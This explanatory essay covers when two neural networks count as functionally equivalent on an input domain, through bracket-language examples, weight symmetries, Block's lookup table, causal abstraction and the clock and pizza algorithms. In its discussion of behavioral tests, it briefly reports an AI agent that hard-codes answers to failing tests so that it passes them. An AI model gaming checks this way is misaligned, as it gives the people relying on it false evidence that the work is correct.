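# Functional equivalence of neural networks relative to an input domain

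## What it means for two networks to agree on a set of inputs

Two neural networks are functionally equivalent on an input domain if they give the same output, by a stated standard of sameness, on every input in that domain. Engineers need this notion when they replace one network with another and want the new one to behave like the original. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give two typical cases: replacing a large network with a smaller one that fits on a less powerful device, and updating a network already in service to make it harder to attack. (SMT solvers are programs that search for a solution to a set of logical and arithmetic constraints.) Researchers who study the internals of networks also need the notion, because they often report that two networks compute the same function in different ways. Whether such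 a report is true depends on which inputs they compared, since two networks can match on every input tested and still differ on others.

### Networks, training and test sets

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, built from a chain of simple operations. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with a very small one, in which one node multiplies the input by 2 and adds 1, and the next turns any negative result into 0. Together they compute f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). The multiplier 2 is a weight and the added 1 is a bias, though people often say "weights" for both. Once the weights are fixed, so is the output for every possible input, even in large networks with billions of weights. A classifier, which is a network that sorts inputs into classes, outputs a list of scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest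 score.

A network's weights determine the function it computes, but different weights can produce the same function. For example, a network that computes 2 · max(0, x + ½) has different weights from f and gives the same output for every number x. A network that skips f's last step and returns 2x + 1 matches f wherever x is −½ or more and nowhere below that, so it is equivalent to f on the domain x ≥ −½ but not on any domain that includes a smaller number.

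The weights come from training. Developers usually start with random weights, run the network on examples with known answers, and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the errors. Two runs with different random starts generally end with different weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the theory of this process as starting with a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and correct answers. The distribution from which the training examples are drawn is called the training distribution.

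Developers hold back some examples to estimate a model's generalization error. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* define this error as the expected loss on a random future example, where the loss is a number that measures how bad a mistake is. The estimate is only reliable for new examples drawn from the same distribution. Inputs that rarely or never occur in the training distribution are out of distribution, and a high test score doesn't guarantee good performance on them. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies the term to whole test sets whose distribution differs from the training distribution. It distinguishes the case of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input does not.

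*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy task in which rules that agree on the test pictures can disagree on others. The task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In both the training pictures and the ordinary test pictures, shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and the object's position each separate the two classes. A standard network trained on these pictures learned the position rule, whereas a person would typically have used shape. Only new kinds of pictures, with the objects moved or resized, can reveal the difference.

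### Four grades of agreement

Let f and g be two networks and D the set of inputs on which we compare them. The strictest grade of agreement requires f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. Eleftheriadis and colleagues call this strict equivalence. It divides networks into non-overlapping families, because if f matches g and g matches h, then f matches h. However, two networks are no longer strictly equivalent if even one score differs in the ninth decimal place.

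Two networks f and g are equivalent within a tolerance ε on a set of inputs D if the distance between f(x) and g(x) stays below ε for every x in D. The distance can be the largest gap between corresponding scores or the sum of all the gaps. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of equivalence relative to an explicit set of inputs, so it is clear which inputs a claim covers. Unlike exact equality, equivalence within a tolerance does not always sort networks into separate groups whose members all agree. Suppose three networks output 0, 0.06 and 0.12 on some input, and ε is 0.1. The middle network agrees with each of the others, but those two differ by 0.12 and so do not agree with each other.

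A classifier's top-ranked class often matters more than its scores. Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent on D if they rank the same class first on every input in D. Eleftheriadis and colleagues give the example of two networks that output (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). Each class gets a different score from the two networks, but both rank the second class first and the other two classes in the same order.

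If two networks give identical outputs, they also agree within any tolerance and have the same top-scoring class, provided ties are broken the same way. Neither of these two weaker kinds of agreement guarantees the other. The scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 in each class but have different top classes, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) differ by 0.3 and have the same one. If every score differs by less than ε between the networks, the top class is sure to be the same when one network's top score leads its next highest by at least 2ε.

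The weakest grade gives up the word "every". Choose a probability distribution P over inputs and ask how likely f and g are to give different top answers on a random draw from P. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, state the version for N given inputs:

disagreement = (number of inputs on which the top answers differ) / N

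If the N inputs are random draws from P, this fraction estimates the probability of disagreement. Even when that probability is low, all the disagreement may fall on a few rare inputs that matter a great deal, and a probability of exactly zero still allows any difference on inputs that P never yields. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may score as highly similar merely because the inputs were easy to classify.

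### Why a larger domain can split networks but not join them

If f and g agree on every input in a set D′ that contains D, they also agree on every input in D. Adding inputs to D therefore cannot make two networks equivalent if they already differ on some input in D, though networks that agree on D may differ on the added inputs.

Enlarging the set of inputs may not immediately separate two networks that agree on it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule that accepts any string made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones with a lookup rule that accepts only 01 and 0011. The two rules agree on every string of up to four symbols. They also agree on strings of five symbols, because both reject all of them. They first differ at six symbols, where only the first rule accepts 000111, and they differ on one more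 string at each longer even length.

Comparing outputs in more detail also makes equivalence stricter. Two networks that match on all their scores also match on anything computed from those scores, such as the winning class. Matching on the winning class does not guarantee matching scores, so moving from "same winner" to "same ranking" to "same scores" can break an equivalence but cannot create one. Shrinking ε has the same effect.

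The disagreement rate behaves differently because it is an average. Adding inputs can lower the rate, even though the number of disagreements never decreases.

### Counting brackets and nesting brackets

Two rules about strings of brackets illustrate this. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks on data that fit both rules in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from the left. Both rules accept `(()())()`, and both reject `((()(())`, which has five opening brackets and three closing ones. The counting rule accepts `(()))(()`, which has four of each, but the nesting rule rejects it because the first five symbols include three closing brackets and only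 two opening ones.

There are 2⁸ = 256 strings of eight brackets. The counting rule accepts those with exactly four opening brackets, and there are 70 ways to place four brackets in eight positions. The nesting rule accepts 14 of those 70. (Of the strings with k opening and k closing brackets, exactly one in k + 1 nests correctly, so k = 4 gives 70 / 5 = 14.) Every string that nests correctly also has equal counts, so the rules disagree only on the other 70 − 14 = 56 strings.

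If the training data omits those 56 strings, 200 remain. Both rules accept the same 14 of these and reject the other 186, so they are strictly equivalent on that domain, and no test drawn from those 200 strings can distinguish a network that counts from one that nests. Each of the 56 omitted strings could be accepted or rejected, so 2⁵⁶ functions, about 72 quadrillion, fit the training data perfectly. The network's inductive bias determines which of them it learns. Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture and the training favors one function over others that fit the data equally well.

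The disagreement rate between the two rules can take almost any value, depending on the inputs:

| Inputs, all equally likely | Strings | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| All strings of length 7 or 8 | 384 | 56 | 14.6% |
| All strings of length 8 | 256 | 56 | 21.9% |
| Strings of length 8 with equal counts | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| The 56 strings left out | 56 | 56 | 100% |

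The drop from 21.9% to 14.6% comes from adding the 128 strings of length 7. Both rules reject all of them, because an odd number of brackets can't balance.

### Extension, algorithm, mechanism and representation

The nesting rule's extension on strings of length 8 is a table of all 256 strings, each marked with whether the rule accepts it. The table lists every input and its output, but not how the output was determined.

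An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function's outputs. One algorithm for the nesting rule keeps a tally that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, and rejects the string if the tally ever falls below zero or ends above it. Another repeatedly deletes adjacent pairs `()` and accepts the string if nothing is left. These algorithms work very differently but compute the same function, because they give the same answer on strings of every length.

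A network that counts and a network that tracks nesting compute different functions, even though they behave alike on the 200 training strings. That domain is too small to show the difference.

A network's mechanism is the internal causal organization by which it turns its input into its output. Two networks that both keep the tally share an algorithm, but their mechanisms might differ. One might store the tally in a single unit, whose activation rises and falls along the string, while the other spreads it over fifty units. Because the organization is causal, if a unit really carries the tally, raising that tally by one halfway through a correctly nested string should make the network reject the string.

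A representation is the pattern of activations that an input produces inside a network. Klabunde and colleagues write a layer's representations as a table with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. Shuffling the neurons, together with their connections, changes the table but not the network's behavior, so comparing representations takes more care than comparing outputs. Li and colleagues place their work in a similar scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, by what algorithm, and in what physical or numerical form.

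### The question in dispute

Two networks can compute the same function through different mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Same behavior, different mechanism* by constructing a network with feedback loops and a chain without any, whose outputs at a fixed delay follow exactly the same law for every input. They also trained 30 networks to track whether the number of ones in a binary sequence is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The constructed pair's equivalence is proved for every input, whereas the accuracy figure shows only that the trained networks agree on the sequences used to measure it.

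Most reports of "same function, different mechanism" concern trained networks. People disagree about how many of these reports really describe different functions that agree on the inputs compared, and about whether knowing a network's mechanism would let anyone predict its outputs on new inputs. Some identify a network with its outputs, so they count two networks as the same for every purpose if their outputs match on the whole domain of interest, even if their mechanisms differ. Others define a network by the algorithm it runs, and think that matching outputs can hide a real difference and that the algorithm is the best guide to how each network will behave on new inputs. A third group expects networks with similar data and architectures to arrive at much the same solution, which would make agreement on familiar inputs good evidence of agreement on less familiar ones. Sceptics, drawing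 on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, reply that any finite record of agreement fits countless rules that diverge on the next input, so the record alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

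## The view that a network is what it outputs

In mathematics, a function is just a set of input-output pairs. "Double x and add 2" and "add 1 to x and double the result" are different instructions for the same function, because 2x + 2 = 2(x + 1) for every x. People who apply this standard to neural networks take what a network computes to be its extension, the set of its input-output pairs, whatever algorithm it runs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) also defines functional equivalence by outputs alone, so networks with different architectures can be equivalent.

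The view also suits the people networks affect. A patient whose scan goes through a network receives its answer, and a regulator who tests the network usually sees only its answers. If a hospital replaced the network with one that gave the same answer to every possible scan, no diagnosis would change.

### Differences in the weights that never reach the output

Many internal differences have no effect on any output. Take a network with one input x and a hidden layer of two units. Both are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which apply an incoming weight and a bias and turn any negative result into 0. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two products:

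y = 4 · max(0, x + 1) + 2 · max(0, 3 − x)

Swapping the two units only changes the order of the terms in the sum. Doubling the first unit's incoming weight and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the doubling.

| Network | First unit (incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight) | Second unit | y at x = −2 | y at x = 2 | y at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 4 | −1, 3, 2 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
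| Units swapped | −1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| First unit rescaled | 2, 2, 2 | −1, 3, 2 | 10 | 14 | 24 |

The outputs match for every other x too, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so infinitely many weight settings give this one function. Other architectures also allow weight changes that leave the function unchanged. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the reordering of attention heads. These are parallel components that each combine information from different parts of the input.

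Deng and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks with at least two units in each hidden layer, swapping units and positively rescaling them are the only sufficiently smooth changes to the weights that preserve the outputs for every setting of the weights. Particular networks can have further equivalents. For networks without any, *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports that one can often reconstruct the weights from the outputs, up to the order and scale of the units. This supports the extensional view, since the full list of such a network's outputs determines almost everything about its weights.

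Rescaling makes a much larger share of the parameters redundant in a small network than in a wide one. In a network with one input and a single layer of 128 units, it makes 128 of the 385 parameters redundant, about a third. (The units can also be ordered in 128! ways, roughly 3.86 × 10²¹⁵.) In a deep network whose layers are all W units wide, Deng and colleagues put the redundant share at about 1/(W + 1), or 0.1% for a width of 1,000. Two large networks can therefore differ in many ways that swapping units and rescaling do not explain.

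Some weights have no effect on the output within a particular domain but do affect it elsewhere. Suppose the network above gains a third unit, max(0, x − 10), with outgoing weight v. For x up to 10, the unit outputs 0, so v can be anything. At x = 11, a network with v = 1,000 gives an output 1,000 higher than one with v = 0. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a similar freedom in the first layer, where the weights can change in any direction in which the input data have no component. For example, if a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training picture, the weight on that pixel has no effect until the network receives a picture in which that pixel is bright. Zhao and colleagues distinguish changes that preserve the output on all inputs from changes that are guaranteed to preserve it only on a given batch of data.

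### Theory and tests that start from behavior

Learning theorists have built the extensional view into their mathematics. PAC-Bayes theory limits how far a network's error on new examples is likely to differ from its error on the training examples. One first chooses a probability distribution P over weight settings, without looking at the data, and training then produces another distribution Q. With n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

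KL(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + log(2√n / δ)] / n

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The guarantee weakens as training moves Q further from P.

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, point out that error depends only on behavior, by which they mean the outputs a weight setting produces. They group together all the settings with the same behavior and split the divergence exactly:

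KL(Q ‖ P) = divergence between the distributions over behaviors + average divergence within the groups

The divergence within the groups does not affect error. Suppose P gives every order of the h hidden units the same probability and training settles on one order. The divergence within the groups is then about log(h!), or 496 for 128 units. With 10,000 examples, this adds about 0.05 to the limit without changing any predictions. Stating the theorem over behaviors removes this term.

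Honavar and colleagues say that this is the old theorem applied to a different space, and that their analysis covers only exact equivalence. The guarantee also covers only the training distribution, as a test score does. It therefore supports ignoring the weights when estimating ordinary test error, but not when judging how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make a related argument about AI agents, which take sequences of actions in an environment. In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, they object to judging agents by their scores alone. In one of their examples, one agent responds to a bug by hard-coding answers to the failing tests, another repairs the algorithm, and both pass every test. They also cite work on walking robots in which a simple oscillator that ignores the robot's sensors was competitive with learned controllers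 on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillator kept working. Cherep and colleagues want researchers to examine agents' actions and to vary the environment in controlled ways.

These examples fit the extensional view well. The two debugging agents wrote different code, so their outputs differed even though their scores matched. However, Cherep and colleagues support the view only in part. They regard research on internal mechanisms as complementary to their own, and they conclude from the history of behaviorism that looking only at inputs and outputs limits understanding.

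### When networks diverge on new inputs

If two networks agree on every test but then disagree on a new kind of input, a defender of the extensional view will say that they never computed the same function, and that whoever called them equivalent chose too small a domain. The counting and nesting rules for brackets are a clear example, because they differ only on strings left out of the training data.

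This reply is correct by the definition of a function, and it may explain many reports of "same function, different mechanism". But it can only be given after the networks disagree on some input, so it doesn't help anyone choose which inputs to add beforehand. In the example with the third unit, someone who reads the weights can see that inputs above 10 need testing, but someone who sees only outputs has to try one by chance.

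### Block's lookup table

Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behavior does not determine what kind of system produced it, a question philosophers of mind have long debated. He rejects the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That idea is a refinement of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

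Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

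Block's table is a function's extension written out in full. If someone filled such a table with a network's replies, the table and the network would agree on the whole domain, so on the extensional view they would compute the same function. Block could accept this and still claim that two systems could match in all their actual and possible behavior but differ in intelligence. His example therefore counts against the stronger thesis that matching outputs make two systems the same for every purpose. But Block does not think that every internal difference matters. He would count Martians who behaved like people as intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles.

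The most common defense is that the table could not exist. Block himself estimates that an hour's conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Drew McDermott (2013) limits the judge to 500 characters a turn, mostly in common words, and still counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn. Fifty turns would need a table with more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries. No network has room for that many, so a network that replies sensibly across such a domain must produce its replies in some more compact way.

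Block answers that the table need only be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. Someone might amend the definition to require that the system avoid an exponentially growing search, but Block points out that this puts a condition on internal processing and so concedes his point. Copeland and Proudfoot, as McDermott reports, avoid this concession by taking Turing to have claimed only that in the actual world, where the table is too big to exist, a machine that passes the test thinks. On this reading, the table's size is only a reason to expect that real systems are not tables, and is not part of the definition.

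The size of a lookup table is a good reason to rule out memorization for hour-long conversations, but not for small domains. A table of all 256 bracket strings takes 256 bits, so a small network could memorize it. The size argument also doesn't rule out mixtures of memory and rules. Block suggests a machine with relatively few stored conversations and a bag of tricks, and McDermott replies that nobody has made a realistic proposal for shrinking the table substantially without doing serious AI research.

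McDermott also doubts that the table would be unintelligent. A computer model of a person that runs for only an hour passes through a finite number of states, so an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table without programmers inventing the replies. He argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the model should attribute the same states to the converted version. Another reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes.

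### Declaring a domain and enforcing it

Block considers the objection that a table recorded last year could not sensibly answer a question about this week's news. He responds that the programmers could make the table imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years. The problem is harder to avoid for networks in use, because nobody can list in advance every input they will receive. The claim that two networks agree on the relevant domain has no definite content until someone specifies that domain. Agents are an especially hard case because they act in open-ended environments they only partly observe.

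Defenders can answer that people are free to declare a domain and enforce it. McDermott does this for the Turing test. His chat system ends the conversation after an hour, ignores anything the judge types past the 500th character, and turns line breaks into spaces so that judges cannot easily draw pictures with characters. He also proposes limits on invented words and punctuation. The set of possible conversations is then finite and exactly defined. An engineer can likewise check a network's inputs and reject any that fall outside stated bounds. A claim of equivalence within those bounds then covers every input the network will process, though the claim still has to be proved.

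Enforcement works best for properties that a simple program can check, such as length or format. Even then, McDermott admits that a determined judge could spread a picture over several turns. The domain that is easy to enforce is often not the one users care about. A program can easily admit only pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, but that domain includes every picture of that size, however strange, which is far too many to compare one by one. "Photographs of streets in ordinary conditions" is closer to what the buyer of a driving system wants. But enforcing that domain would require another classifier to decide which pictures qualify, and that classifier could also fail on new kinds of input.

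## The view that a network is the algorithm it runs

On this view, two networks are the same if they run the same algorithm, and matching outputs are only evidence that they do. An algorithm determines outputs even for inputs nobody has tried. Someone who knew a network ran the tally algorithm for brackets, for example, could work out its answer to a string of 1,000 brackets without testing it. Similarly, an engineer can ask how a network turns a photograph of a street into an answer, even though nobody can list every such photograph.

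### Levels of description

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents information. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For the nesting rule, the computational level covers which strings to accept, the algorithmic level might include the tally, and the implementation level covers which units hold the tally and with what weights.

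In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) place research on network internals at Marr's algorithmic level. They point out that researchers already know every low-level fact about a network, including every weight, but still lack an explanation that a person can follow.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. Pylyshyn wanted psychological models to be strongly equivalent to people. He took reaction times as one kind of evidence, since a good model should need more steps on the problems that take people longer. Researchers can learn little from timing about the procedure of a network that performs the same number of operations on every input. But they can read and alter the network's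 internal state, which they can rarely do with a person.

Very different networks can run the same algorithm, just as people can play chess with plastic pieces or with coconuts in the sand. McGrath and Russin (2024) use the chess example in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* to argue that, contrary to a common inference, physical details can still be relevant to someone studying the higher level. A spectator who did not know the rules could infer from the matching size and shape of the front-row pieces that they probably all move the same way. Details of a network's weights can likewise be evidence about its algorithm without being part of what defines it.

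### When two algorithms are the same

Strong equivalence requires a standard for "the same procedure". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise, all-purpose standard exists. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version divides the larger by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 21 and 6 the remainder is 3, which divides 6 exactly, so the answer is 3. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until the two are equal. The 21 becomes 15, 9 and then 3, and the 6 then becomes 3.

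Most mathematicians would call both the division and subtraction versions the Euclidean algorithm. However, the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who has not learned division can carry it out. But this difference can disappear at a lower level of description. A simple machine that writes numbers as rows of marks would naturally divide by repeated subtraction, so both versions could become the same program.

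Blass and colleagues add that whether two programs implement the same algorithm depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program stores a long intermediate result, while another saves memory by recomputing each character of that result when needed. A programmer with very little memory would call these different algorithms, but one with plenty of memory and time might consider the difference a detail.

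Even one person with one purpose can judge sameness of algorithm inconsistently. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing an item, called the pivot, and separating the smaller items from the larger ones. A common version uses the median of three items as the pivot. Changing three to five, or five to seven, hardly makes a new algorithm. But enough such changes produce a program that finds the median of the whole list before it starts, which is nearly as much work as sorting. As with agreement within a tolerance, each program in a chain can count as the same as the next even though the first and last do not count as the same.

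Later authors have proposed narrower standards. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, or records of the steps a program takes. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with the earlier paper, uses a distance metric. Both proposals still require choosing a level of detail. A claim that two networks run the same algorithm must specify that level, just as a claim that they agree must specify a domain.

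### Testing whether a network runs a given algorithm

Causal abstraction makes the level of detail explicit. A simple causal model abstracts a network if it correctly predicts what happens when someone interferes with the network's internals. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task about four shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon. The right answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and False otherwise.

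The researcher first proposes an algorithm and writes it as a causal model. Here the model has two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second pair does. The output is True when these variables have the same value.

Next, the researcher locates the variables in the network. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which four neurons in the first hidden layer carry the first variable and the other four carry the second.

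The test is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. In a second input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. The researcher runs the network on the second input, records the activations of the four neurons that should carry the first variable, and copies them into the run on the base input. According to the algorithm, neither pair now counts as matching, so the output should change to True. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying language models' internals, calls this predicted output the counterfactual label.

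Finally, the researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs and computes the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (number of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output) / (number of swaps)

The example has 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose the two inputs for a swap of one variable. Replacing both variables, each with a value from a separate input, gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. The handmade network gives the predicted output every time. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a score of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means it does so approximately. With large language models, researchers usually aim for approximate abstraction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also describes the score as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is.

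Trained networks are harder to test because no single group of neurons has to hold a given variable. Geiger and colleagues report that they could not tell from the weights of a network trained on the shapes task whether it used the proposed algorithm. A computer search then found a rotation of the hidden layer's activations, in effect a new set of axes, under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network.

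If the two inputs in a swap are identical, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy. Causal abstraction thus compares outputs, as the extensional view does, but over a larger set of cases that combines inputs with internal changes. A network that had memorized all 81 answers would have perfect ordinary accuracy but could fail many of the swaps, because it need not keep the two comparisons in separate places. The score is still an average over the inputs that the researcher chose, so a perfect score on short strings of brackets, for instance, would not guarantee that the network keeps a tally on long ones.

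### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

Researchers may not know which algorithms to propose for a complex task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying it. An interpretation here is an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. Because others have shown that several algorithms can fit one network, Sun and Toneva compare families of networks instead of single ones. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

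To compare networks A and B, they first make a variant of A by altering parts that have no effect on the task, so the variant should have A's interpretation. They then measure how well a linear transformation converts A's representations into the variant's and back, and do the same for A and B. If B shares A's interpretation, it should be closer to A than the variant is about half the time. They repeat the comparison with A and B exchanged. If s counts how often a network was closer to its own variant over n rounds of two comparisons each, the score is:

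congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 1 if the networks' own variants win half the comparisons, and 0 if they win all of them.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-coded transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same solution scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. Two networks with 96% accuracy can disagree on up to 8% of inputs, so some of these pairs may differ in function as well as in algorithm.

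They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different internal components. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

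Their theorems limit how different two interpretations can be when the networks' representations are similar. The limit is weak when an interpretation is so coarse that very different networks implement it. In the extreme case, an interpretation that specifies only the outputs fits every network with those outputs, so strong equivalence becomes the same as weak equivalence.

### The clock and the pizza

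The best-known case of different algorithms for one task is addition modulo 59. To add two numbers from 0 to 58 this way, one subtracts 59 from their sum if it is 59 or more, so 40 + 30 = 11. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task in *The Clock and the Pizza*. A network receives one of the 59² = 3,481 possible pairs (a, b) and scores each possible answer c. The c with the highest score is the network's answer.

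Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a goes to the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. Networks usually use several circles with different values of k.

The clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found, adds the angles of a and b and scores each c by how close its angle is to the total:

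clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb. The network's attention mechanism can do this multiplication.

The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which is:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to find which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute |z| as max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The result is approximately:

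pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor does not depend on c. It therefore shrinks the scores of all 59 answers in the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged. Because 59 is odd, the factor is never exactly zero, but it is small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The following scores come from the two formulas with k = 1, for three pairs that all add up to 40:

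| Pair | Clock score for 40 | Pizza score for 40 | Clock lead over next answer | Pizza lead over next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| 10, 30 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.0057 | 0.0027 |
| 5, 35 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.0057 | 0.00015 |

If a clock network and a pizza network are both right on all 3,481 pairs, their answers cannot differ on a new input, because the networks only accept the numbers from 0 to 58, each of which has a learned vector. The two networks compute the same function by different mechanisms if the output is the highest-scoring answer, but they compute different functions on the same domain if the output is the full list of scores. Multiplying one network's scores by a constant would not make them match the other's, because the ratio between the two networks' scores changes from pair to pair.

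Zhong and colleagues found these patterns in trained networks. One network had constant attention, which removes an easy way to multiply. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how much the score for the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for a standard network, which they classified as a clock.

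When only the three main circles were kept, the standard network still answered every pair correctly, but the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. Many other networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements largely unexplained.

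### One algorithm or two

In a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the clock and the pizza as two versions of one strategy, modeled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, rather than as different algorithms. The theorem implies that a whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. For example, a remainder of 3 on division by 7 allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, a remainder of 10 on division by 13 allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

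Since 59 is prime, it can't be split up this way, but a network can do something similar with its circles. Each circle gives high scores to the right answer and its neighbors, and the neighbors differ between circles. On the circle with k = 1, the neighbors of 40 are 39 and 41. On the circle with k = 2, they are 10 and 11. Only 40 scores highest on both. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For 59, their formula implies that four randomly chosen circles have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of 0.4 over every other answer. One circle in the clock formula gives a lead of 0.0057.

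They tested the account on networks with one to four layers. Replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves usually left accuracy unchanged, as the account predicts. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice. They reanalyzed one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the combined input to the first-layer neurons for a given circle formed a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm requires. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair (*a*, *b*) activated each neuron most. In both transformer designs, *a* was close to *b* in most of these pairs.

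Their own statistics still separate the two kinds of transformer, however. The results overlap on the measures that Zhong and colleagues had designed, but the differences are far too large to be chance. There is good evidence that the networks share a broad strategy and much of their first-layer geometry, but it does not show that their scores follow one formula.

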